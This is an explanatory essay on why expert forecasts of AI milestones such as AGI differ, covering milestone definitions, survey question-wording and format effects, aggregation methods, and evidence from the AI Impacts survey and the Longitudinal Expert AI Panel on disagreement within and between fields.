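# Why experts keep disagreeing about AI timelines, and what that means for narrow forecasts

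## What an AI timeline is and how far experts' timelines differ

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, such as matching human experts at nearly all mental work. People mostly want one as a deadline, to know which plans can still produce results before the technology changes the world. Published timelines differ widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected that AI able to take over AI research from humans would arrive in 2027. That spring, the median expert on a standing panel had put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

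An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which a milestone might arrive, though people usually quote it as a single year. If F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, the median is the year in which F reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the year in which F reaches 10% (the 10th percentile) to the year in which it reaches 90% (the 90th), so the forecaster gives the milestone a 1 in 5 chance of falling outside it. The mode is the single most likely year, when F climbs most steeply. F may never reach 100%, because a forecaster may think the milestone could never arrive.

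A forecast's most likely year can fall before its median, and its 80% interval can extend decades beyond both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, is one of the best-known proponents of short timelines. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Its mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

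Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, but the shape of this distribution is typical. The median came three years after the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile came more than twenty years after the median. Statisticians call this a right skew, with a steep rise on the early side and a long tail on the late side. It arises because the event cannot happen before today, whereas obstacles could delay it by almost any amount. So a forecaster can consistently hold that 2028 is the most likely year and that 2028 will probably pass without the event. Ord also divides the same distribution into American presidential terms, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to all later terms together. Ord thinks a listener who heard only "four years" would take it to mean something like three to five.

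Many news outlets misread *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) in this way. It describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and they reported it as a precise prediction. The authors later added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Timelines can also spread in two ways. Within-forecaster uncertainty is the width of one person's distribution, and between-forecaster disagreement is the distance between different people's central estimates. The two are easy to confuse in a survey result because analysts have to pool many people's distributions into one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the procedure for a large survey of AI researchers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's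 answers, then combines the curves. Both the fitting and the combining take judgement. The year reported in headlines comes from the combined curve and may not match any individual researcher's estimate.

### The milestones and the forecasters

"AGI" usually means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work, but nearly every forecaster sets a different threshold. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects on the world. Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

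The AI Futures Project uses its own, finer set of milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone in Kokotajlo's distribution above, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecast for one milestone can't be used as a forecast for another, and the wording of a question alone can move the answer by decades.

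Who makes the forecasts matters about as much. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that the public has only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses", a description that seems fair.

Leaders of AI companies see unreleased systems before anyone else, and they also have money to raise. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AGI could be two to three years away (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Early in 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly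 by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why Anthropic's prediction was unlikely to come true.

Published AI researchers are a much larger group with less of a commercial stake in their forecasts, though knowing a class of algorithms well doesn't make someone good at forecasting a whole field. The AI Impacts survey is the main source on their views. Its latest round, which the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) describes, went to 19,874 addresses, and the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

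Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on near-term political events, and they tend to know less about AI. Metaculus is an online platform that aggregates forecasts from anyone, and its AGI question seems to attract people unusually interested in AI. Economists are on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, along with AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. The panel answers a new set of questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026.

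### Where the forecasts stand

As of November 2026, the most recent of these forecasts are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest revision. The table lists them with the others, earliest dates first.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central estimate | Spread, where stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January–February 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Almost certainly by 2030 | Forethought |
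| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development much | 2027 | – | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – | Lifland and colleagues |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI: full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | – | Tom's Guide |
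| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI: four conditions, including robotics | 2033 | 25% by 2029 | 80,000 Hours |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years away | Forethought |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | – | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, strict definition | 2047, if before 2100 | – | Forecasting Research Institute |
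| Expert panel, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, strict definition | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The panel in the last two rows used a demanding definition: a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median answer was 80%. They then forecast the year, assuming this happens. Multiplying the 80% by the experts' conditional probabilities gives a rough unconditional forecast of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the even-odds year in the later 2050s. The forecast is rough because the medians may come from different people. The experts' 26-year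 range, from 2039 to 2065, covers only the middle half of their probability, so an 80% interval would be wider.

AI Impacts published its figure in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, and some of them would surely answer differently now. A poll from October 2026 hints at this, though it covered only 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The pollsters' definition of AGI was less demanding than the expert panel's, requiring only the level of a well-trained person across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

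The AI Futures rows are very new and rest heavily on one report. On 5 November 2026 the research group METR reported on the pace of development at Anthropic, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks there. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR found that progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions at that time gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's report. Within days of the report, all of them thought a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the distribution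 that Ord reproduces had its 10th percentile in 2027, but the group now gives a 35 to 65% chance of it arriving before 2028.

It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Some observers who found the report persuasive still stopped short of the group's conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the extrapolations outright. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the shortfall is growing.

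### Everyone has moved, and the gap is still there

Forecasters on all sides expect these milestones sooner than they did in 2020. The median on Metaculus was then about 50 years away, and by February 2026 it stood at 2033. In the AI Impacts surveys the even-odds year for high-level machine intelligence went from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. The superforecasters on the expert panel now give roughly 40% by 2047, if one multiplies their two answers as above, although the two groups were forecasting different definitions. Hassabis spoke of five to ten years in December 2025, of around 2030 in May 2026, and of 2028 or 2029 that October. (News outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.)

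Timelines have moved in both directions. In the year before February 2026, the Metaculus median moved later by two years. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was once 2027. He then lengthened his timelines, shortened them in the spring of 2026, and shortened them again, sharply, in November. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is Ord's example of a forecaster with long timelines. Erdil's timelines shortened over the years in which Kokotajlo's lengthened, but his median for the full automation of remote work was still 2045.

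Forecasters who expected faster progress have mostly been more accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Most of the expert panel expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and a model reached that level in the spring. However, this evidence concerns benchmarks and revenue over a short period, and most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. That matters most for Ord's milestone, which requires a doubled rate of scientific and technological progress as well as a very capable system.

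Both long and short timelines have become shorter, but they remain far apart. The policy researcher Helen Toner, whom Ord cites, observes that a "long" timeline used to mean no sign of AGI for at least thirty years and now often means ten or twenty. The AI Futures Project expects its researcher milestone in about a year, while the panel's experts put AGI 24 years off. Different milestones account for part of that gap, but it is still very large for people who follow the same technology.

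"Short" and "long" describe where the middle of a forecast lies, while "narrow" and "broad" describe how sure the forecaster is of that middle. A timeline is narrow if its 80% interval covers only a few years and broad if the interval covers decades. Kokotajlo's distribution in Ord's essay was short and broad. Amodei's statements of early 2025 were short and narrow, with almost all the probability before 2030. Being sure that AGI will come between 2048 and 2052 would be a long and narrow forecast, which hardly anyone defends. A 50% chance of AGI before 2028 doesn't make a forecast narrow by itself, because the width also depends on where the other half of the probability lies.

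Ord thinks forecasts should be broad when experts persistently disagree. His own interval starts about three years out, though he told Wiblin (2026) in July that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. A narrow timeline implies that many informed people, some with decades of experience in fields the forecaster barely knows, are giving substantial probability to years that deserve almost none. Does their continued disagreement make such a forecast unreasonable, even for someone who has looked at the evidence closely?

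## How much of the gap comes from definitions and question wording

A good part of the difference between published timelines comes from differences in the questions asked. The AI Impacts survey is the best evidence for this, because its organisers asked randomly chosen members of one population different questions. The latest results, from December 2024, are in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About 10% of the people invited replied. They gave even odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098, according to Portfolio, 56 years later than the 2042 they gave for high-level machine intelligence.

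### Tasks and occupations

The organisers change the questions very little between rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full wording for 2022 and 2023. The question about high-level machine intelligence concerns every task. The question about "full automation of labor" applies the same standard to occupations, and the milestone is reached when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the organisers tell respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as eligibility for a jury.

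An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can beat people at every task should also be able to beat them at every occupation. The two milestones should therefore arrive at about the same time, and there is no obvious reason for the second to take another half-century. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. But random assignment is very unlikely to have produced two groups of that size with such different views about AI.

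The gap goes back to the first survey round, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers collectively gave full automation of labor a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. Their 50% date for full automation was about 75 years later than their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence. That difference was 104 years in the 2022 round, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The gap has narrowed since 2022, but it is still three times as long as the researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence.

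Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team also calls the cause unclear but allows that differences in definition and presentation may contribute. One possible cause is that only the task question includes an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Without that instruction, respondents who worry about a war or a collapse might add some years to their forecasts, but they would have to think such a disruption very likely to add sixty.

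The questions that precede the occupation question seem a more likely explanation. Respondents first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and forecast that too. By the time they reach the question about all occupations, they have a specific, hard-to-automate job in mind, whereas "every task" may bring to mind only typical tasks. If this is right, the later date comes from people who have taken the word "every" more seriously, which doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

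In a third set of questions in the 2023 survey, researchers estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating their estimates at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the task forecast of 24 years for high-level machine intelligence than to the 93 years for full automation of labor. This is weak support for the earlier date, because each answer concerned a single research area, and machines could do everything only once the slowest area reached human level.

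Articles that report a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

### Years, probabilities and the combined curve

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and name the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half get fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and give the probability that the milestone will have arrived within each. The format should make no difference to someone with a settled forecast F(t), because both sets of answers would come from the same curve.

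The fixed-years format produced later forecasts than the fixed-probabilities format in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For high-level machine intelligence in 2023, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance within 17 years with fixed probabilities and within 34 years with fixed years. In the raw answers, the median respondent asked for the date of a 50% chance said 20 years, but the median respondent asked for the probability at 20 years said 30%. For retail salespeople, the median probability of automation by 2073 was 90% in the fixed-years format, but at least 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities format put the 90% date well before 2073.

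It is unclear which question format gets closer to what researchers believe, and the published figures mix the two. This matters when comparing surveys, because a factor of two in the waiting time can move a forecast from the early 2040s to the late 2050s even if opinions are the same.

Turning the answers into one date adds more choices. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers. It then averages the curves year by year, and the headline year is when the average reaches 50%. A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points, and Adamczewski found some bad fits. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. However, these errors barely affected the combined curve.

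The method of combining answers matters more. Adamczewski preferred, with some hesitation, to use the median curve instead of the average. He also preferred to pool the task and occupation answers with equal weight, because he saw them as two phrasings of one question. His combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2073. The same survey data can therefore support a headline date of 2047 (tasks), 2073 (both) or 2116 (occupations).

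The occupation figure is especially unstable. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one, so an average of about 50% describes hardly anyone. The average also stays near 50% for a long time, so a small change in the size of the clusters can move the headline year by decades. That may partly explain why the date went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116 over three rounds.

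### Competing definitions of AGI

The term AGI is even more open to interpretation than the AI Impacts wording, because each organisation sets its own threshold. The expert panel's definition is strict. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever is hardest to automate. It also requires the system to be on sale, which excludes models that a company uses only internally, and caps the cost, which excludes systems that reach the standard at enormous expense.

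Under looser definitions, AGI may already be here. More than a fifth of the researchers in the October 2026 poll that Playtech reports thought it was, although the pollsters' definition required a system to handle tasks it was not trained for. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that AI had already reached AGI. Other researchers would use psychometric tests to decide. Someone who agrees with that article and someone who expects AGI in 2050 might agree about what today's models can do and disagree only about what "AGI" means.

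Definitions can't explain every difference, because people don't seem to respond to fine distinctions between them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do currently. The word "almost" should make this milestone much easier to reach than the AI Impacts one, since the last few tasks may take the longest. Yet respondents overall gave it even odds by 2060, practically the same year AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022.

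The panel's experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts survey, 2050 against 2042, although their milestone looks easier on the whole. The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence, which covers physical work, allows no exceptions among tasks, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's AGI has to be commercially available, but it covers only non-physical work, requires 90% of the tasks in each occupation, and may cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered in the spring of 2026, after more than a year of further progress. Definitions can't explain why its date is later, and the likelier causes are the choice of respondents and the form of the question.

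### Forecasting what a panel will say

Nobody can look up whether AGI exists, so the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panelists to forecast when a majority of them will judge that it does. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2045, should answer 2045. The question could also make answers earlier, if panelists think their colleagues might be convinced too soon. This probably shifts answers by years at most, but it makes the forecast partly about the other panelists.

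Questions of this type are easy to misreport. In an earlier one, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute's report presented as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. After critics objected on the Effective Altruism Forum and the pseudonymous blogger titotal discussed the error with the Institute, it corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that had announced the panel. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Titotal then published a full explanation of the error.

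The two readings can be far apart. Let p be the probability that progress really is rapid, a the share of panelists who will say so if it is, and b the share who will say so if it isn't. The expected share is then

s = pa + (1 − p)b.

This equals p if the panel will be unanimous and correct either way, with a = 1 and b = 0. Suppose instead that an expert expects 70% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens and 20% to report it if it doesn't. A forecast of s = 23% then implies p is only 6%. An expert who gives rapid progress no chance should still answer 23% if they expect 23% of the panel to report it mistakenly. So 23% is compatible with quite different beliefs about AI, and the Institute's original wording made the experts sound more definite than they were.

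### Quoting different parts of one forecast

People can also agree and still sound opposed. The median answers to the fixed-probabilities question in 2023 were 5 years for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Two people could both hold this forecast and describe it differently. One, worried about being unprepared, could say that machines might be able to do everything by 2028. The other, asked when it will most likely happen, could answer "the 2030s, or some time after that". A journalist could easily present these answers as opposing views.

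People tend to quote different parts of a forecast for different purposes. When arguing for precautions, it is right to cite an early year by which the milestone has a 10% chance of being reached, while the median is more natural when someone asks for a prediction. A fair comparison uses the same percentile of each forecast, for milestones as similar as possible.

That comparison removes some disagreements but not the best-known one, which no choice of percentile or definition can reconcile. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo gave even odds to Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 2030. The panel's experts gave only about a 20% chance by 2039 to a milestone that is, if anything, easier. That figure allows for their doubt that the milestone will arrive before 2100 at all.

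### The same question in the same format

The AI Impacts data also show how much researchers disagree when the wording and format are both fixed. The table gives the 2023 answers before any curve-fitting, as Adamczewski reports them. About 70% of responses fall between the first and last answer columns.

| Question and format | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task: years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
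| Every task: chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Every occupation: years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Every occupation: chance within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

For the task question with fixed probabilities, the central answers range from 2030 to 2073, and nearly a third of respondents fall outside that range. This 43-year spread between forecasters is smaller than the gap between the task and occupation headlines, but much larger than the 17-year gap between the two question formats. The published charts can hide this spread because the narrow band around the combined curve shows only how precisely the survey has measured the average. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

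Some of this spread is probably noise. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the survey, and many may never have worked out a timeline before. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so heavily on framing, rather than call this disagreement. People can also read the same words differently, although AI Impacts tests its questions by having trial respondents think aloud as they answer. But noise is a poor explanation for a difference between 4% and 75% on a plain question about the next 20 years. These respondents had all recently published at one of the same six AI venues.

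## Whether the disagreement runs between fields or within them

People often say that those who build AI expect fast progress and economists expect slow progress. If this were the main source of disagreement about AI timelines, a forecaster could improve a forecast by asking which field knows more about the question. Asking that would help much less if economists disagreed with each other as much as they disagree with computer scientists.

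A chart by the economist Tom Cunningham seems to support the view that AI timelines differ by profession. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected published estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), he sorts the forecasts into two groups, "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Almost all the economists expect AI to add less than 3% a year, while the insiders expect much more, in one case 30%. These are forecasts of economic effects, not AI timelines, but anyone who expects 30% growth within a decade presumably also expects very capable AI within a decade.

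The best data on whether the professions really differ come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and they mostly contradict the story.

### Who is on the panel and what they forecast

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and first three monthly waves of a survey panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. In those waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

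The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. For computer science, it invited highly cited AI researchers and people with top-rated papers at the leading conferences. It invited economists who were highly cited on AI and technology, belonged to a standing panel of prominent American economists, or had attended economics conferences on AI. For industry, it invited contributors to the most advanced models and employees of AI companies that had raised a lot of money. Policy researchers came from think tanks and similar organisations, including Brookings and RAND. Invitees could also recommend colleagues.

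Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. It calculates the prizes with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

Most of the questions have answers that can be measured on a fixed date, usually in 2027, 2030 or 2040. For example, panelists forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles and the share of American electricity that AI will use. A few questions are broader, such as how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of electricity or the printing press. The field comparison below draws on 14 questions from these waves, none of which is about the date of AGI.

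### Splitting the spread in two

A group's forecasts can be spread out because each member is unsure or because the members disagree. The law of total variance separates the two. Suppose forecaster i has a distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the analyst pools everyone's distributions with equal weight. Then

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The first term is within-forecaster uncertainty and the second is between-forecaster disagreement.

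In a hypothetical example, two people forecast when AGI will arrive. One has a mean of 2034 and a standard deviation of 5 years, and the other has a mean of 2046 and a standard deviation of 7 years. Their variances are 25 and 49, which average 37. Each mean is 6 years from the midpoint of 2040, so the variance of the means is 36. The pooled variance is therefore 73, a standard deviation of about 8.5 years, and disagreement between the two accounts for 36/73, or 49%, of that variance.

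This percentage is relative, so it doesn't measure how far apart people are. If both forecasters doubled their standard deviations, the first term would rise to 148 and disagreement would make up only 20% of the total, although their forecasts would still be 12 years apart.

Across all the questions on which panelists could express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that within-forecaster uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and between-forecaster disagreement 51%. A typical expert's own uncertainty is therefore about as large as the disagreement among experts. The average squared difference between the means of two randomly chosen experts is twice the variance of the means, so with a 49/51 split, the typical gap between two experts is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of one expert's own forecast. If all the distributions were normal and equally wide, and the means were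 also normally distributed, more than a third of experts' central estimates would fall outside the 80% interval of another randomly chosen expert. Real forecasts don't fit these assumptions exactly, so this is a rough estimate of how often one expert's best guess is something another expert considers unlikely.

The share of forecast variance that comes from disagreement varies by question. For the share of work hours in which people will use generative AI, disagreement made up 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% in forecasts for 2030. For the share of new-drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement made up 59% of the variance in forecasts for both 2027 and 2030.

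These figures are also less exact than they look. The institute usually asks forecasters for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and fits a curve to them. Variance depends heavily on the tails of that curve, which the forecasters never specified. The result is probably no more precise than "about half and half".

### Comparing the fields

The same law can split the disagreement itself into differences between colleagues in the same field and differences between field averages. Suppose two computer scientists have central estimates of 2034 and 2046, and two economists have 2036 and 2048. The variance within each field is 36, and the field averages, 2040 and 2042, have a variance of only 1. Field then accounts for 1/37 of the disagreement, or less than 3%. If the computer scientists instead have 2034 and 2036 and the economists have 2046 and 2048, the overall disagreement is the same, but field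 accounts for 36/37 of it. The common story implies something like the second case.

The panel's disagreement appears to run mostly within fields rather than between them. Murphy and colleagues compared four fields in pairs on 68 forecasts, which came from 14 questions with several dates and percentiles each. Four fields make six pairs, so there were 408 tests. At the 5% threshold they used, about 20 tests would be significant by chance even if the fields were identical. They found 32, or 7.8%, which they consider similar to what chance would produce.

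Thirty-two would be surprisingly many if the tests were independent, but they overlap a great deal. The same people answered several versions of each question, so one chance difference between two groups can turn up in many of the tests. Some of the 32 may still reflect real differences.

A more serious objection is that the groups are small. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. A test comparing two groups of 60 has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and it will miss many smaller ones. But even a difference that large between two fields of equal size would account for only about 6% of the variance in their combined answers. Small differences should also have shown up in the total number of significant results. If every pair of fields had differed by a fifth of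 a standard deviation on every forecast, about a fifth of the tests would have been significant. Field can therefore explain at most a small part of the disagreement on these questions.

Experts across the whole group clearly disagreed with one another. A quarter of them thought that AI-discovered drugs would make up at least half of new-drug sales in 2040, and another quarter thought they would make up 10% or less. On the speed of AI progress, one expert wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", and another called the panel's rapid-progress scenario "unhinged".

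### Superforecasters and company leaders

Forecasts differ slightly more by forecasting record than by field. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasting, were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of the 68 forecasts. They predicted less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Some of the differences were large. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about AI-discovered drugs, which they expected to account for 45% of sales in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

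The panel's fourth wave, from November and December 2025, had a similar pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and that experts tended to predict more progress where the two groups differed. But by the eighth wave, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

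Different groups can agree and still all be wrong. In the fourth wave, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The leaders of AI companies disagree with the panel much more than any of its groups disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, and Elon Musk, who gave a probability of about 100% that AI will exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030. They acknowledge that such statements can't be compared directly with the panel's answers. But the difference is too large for wording to explain, since the panel's experts later put AGI at 2050.

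The panel's industry members do not forecast systematically faster progress than its economists, which is evidence against a divide between the AI industry and everyone else. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel is good evidence about the AI industry in general but weak evidence about whether staff at the leading laboratories agree with their bosses. Those staff may well have shorter timelines than other people in the industry, because they work with models that outsiders have not seen.

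### Why the growth chart looks so different

Economists and people in the AI industry may make similar forecasts and still be clearly separated on Cunningham's chart, partly because the forecasters on it were answering different questions. The 30% growth figure comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI. Cunningham notes that the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally predict growth of that size over the next ten years. Many of the low estimates, by contrast, come from counting the tasks that AI could plausibly take over within a decade and adding up the savings.

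The economist Anton Korinek co-wrote estimates of both kinds in Cunningham's table. In 2023, he, Baily and Brynjolfsson estimated that AI could add 2.8% a year. The following year, he and Suh estimated 18% for a scenario in which AI automates all work within 20 years. The difference comes mainly from what he and Suh assumed about AI, which is what a timeline is supposed to forecast.

The forecasters on the chart may not be typical of their professions, because people who publish a forecast of AI's effect on growth have usually thought about it a lot and have a case to make. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) put the same questions to academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. In all five groups the median respondent expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual baseline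 forecasts of about 2%, and the medians also implied substantial advances in AI by 2030. These are again economic forecasts and cannot date AGI, but they are strong evidence against reading the chart as a comparison of two professions, since the median employee of an AI company was far from the insiders' end of it.

### Who answers surveys

Most of the people the institute approached did not take part, which is the main reason to doubt the panel's result. The table gives Murphy and colleagues' counts by the field in which the institute originally listed each person. These counts differ from those above, which go by people's current jobs and include colleagues whom other invitees recommended.

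| Field | People in the sampling frame | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to improve the world, made up 14% of the invitees and 28% of the respondents. The institute defined such ties broadly and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. People in both groups tend to take short timelines seriously, so these two biases probably push the forecasts in opposite directions.

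The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to respondents from under-represented groups. This hardly changed the forecasts, with a median change of zero and a maximum of 0.38 standard deviations. But weighting can only correct each group's share of the sample. The institute still has to assume that the laboratory employees who answered are typical of those who didn't, which could easily be wrong if the people with the shortest timelines are also the busiest.

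The sample of economists has a similar problem. Many were invited because they study AI, and they may take it more seriously than economists in general. A survey of the whole profession might find a larger gap, but it wouldn't necessarily be a better comparison for assessing AI timelines, because it would include many economists who have never thought about the question.

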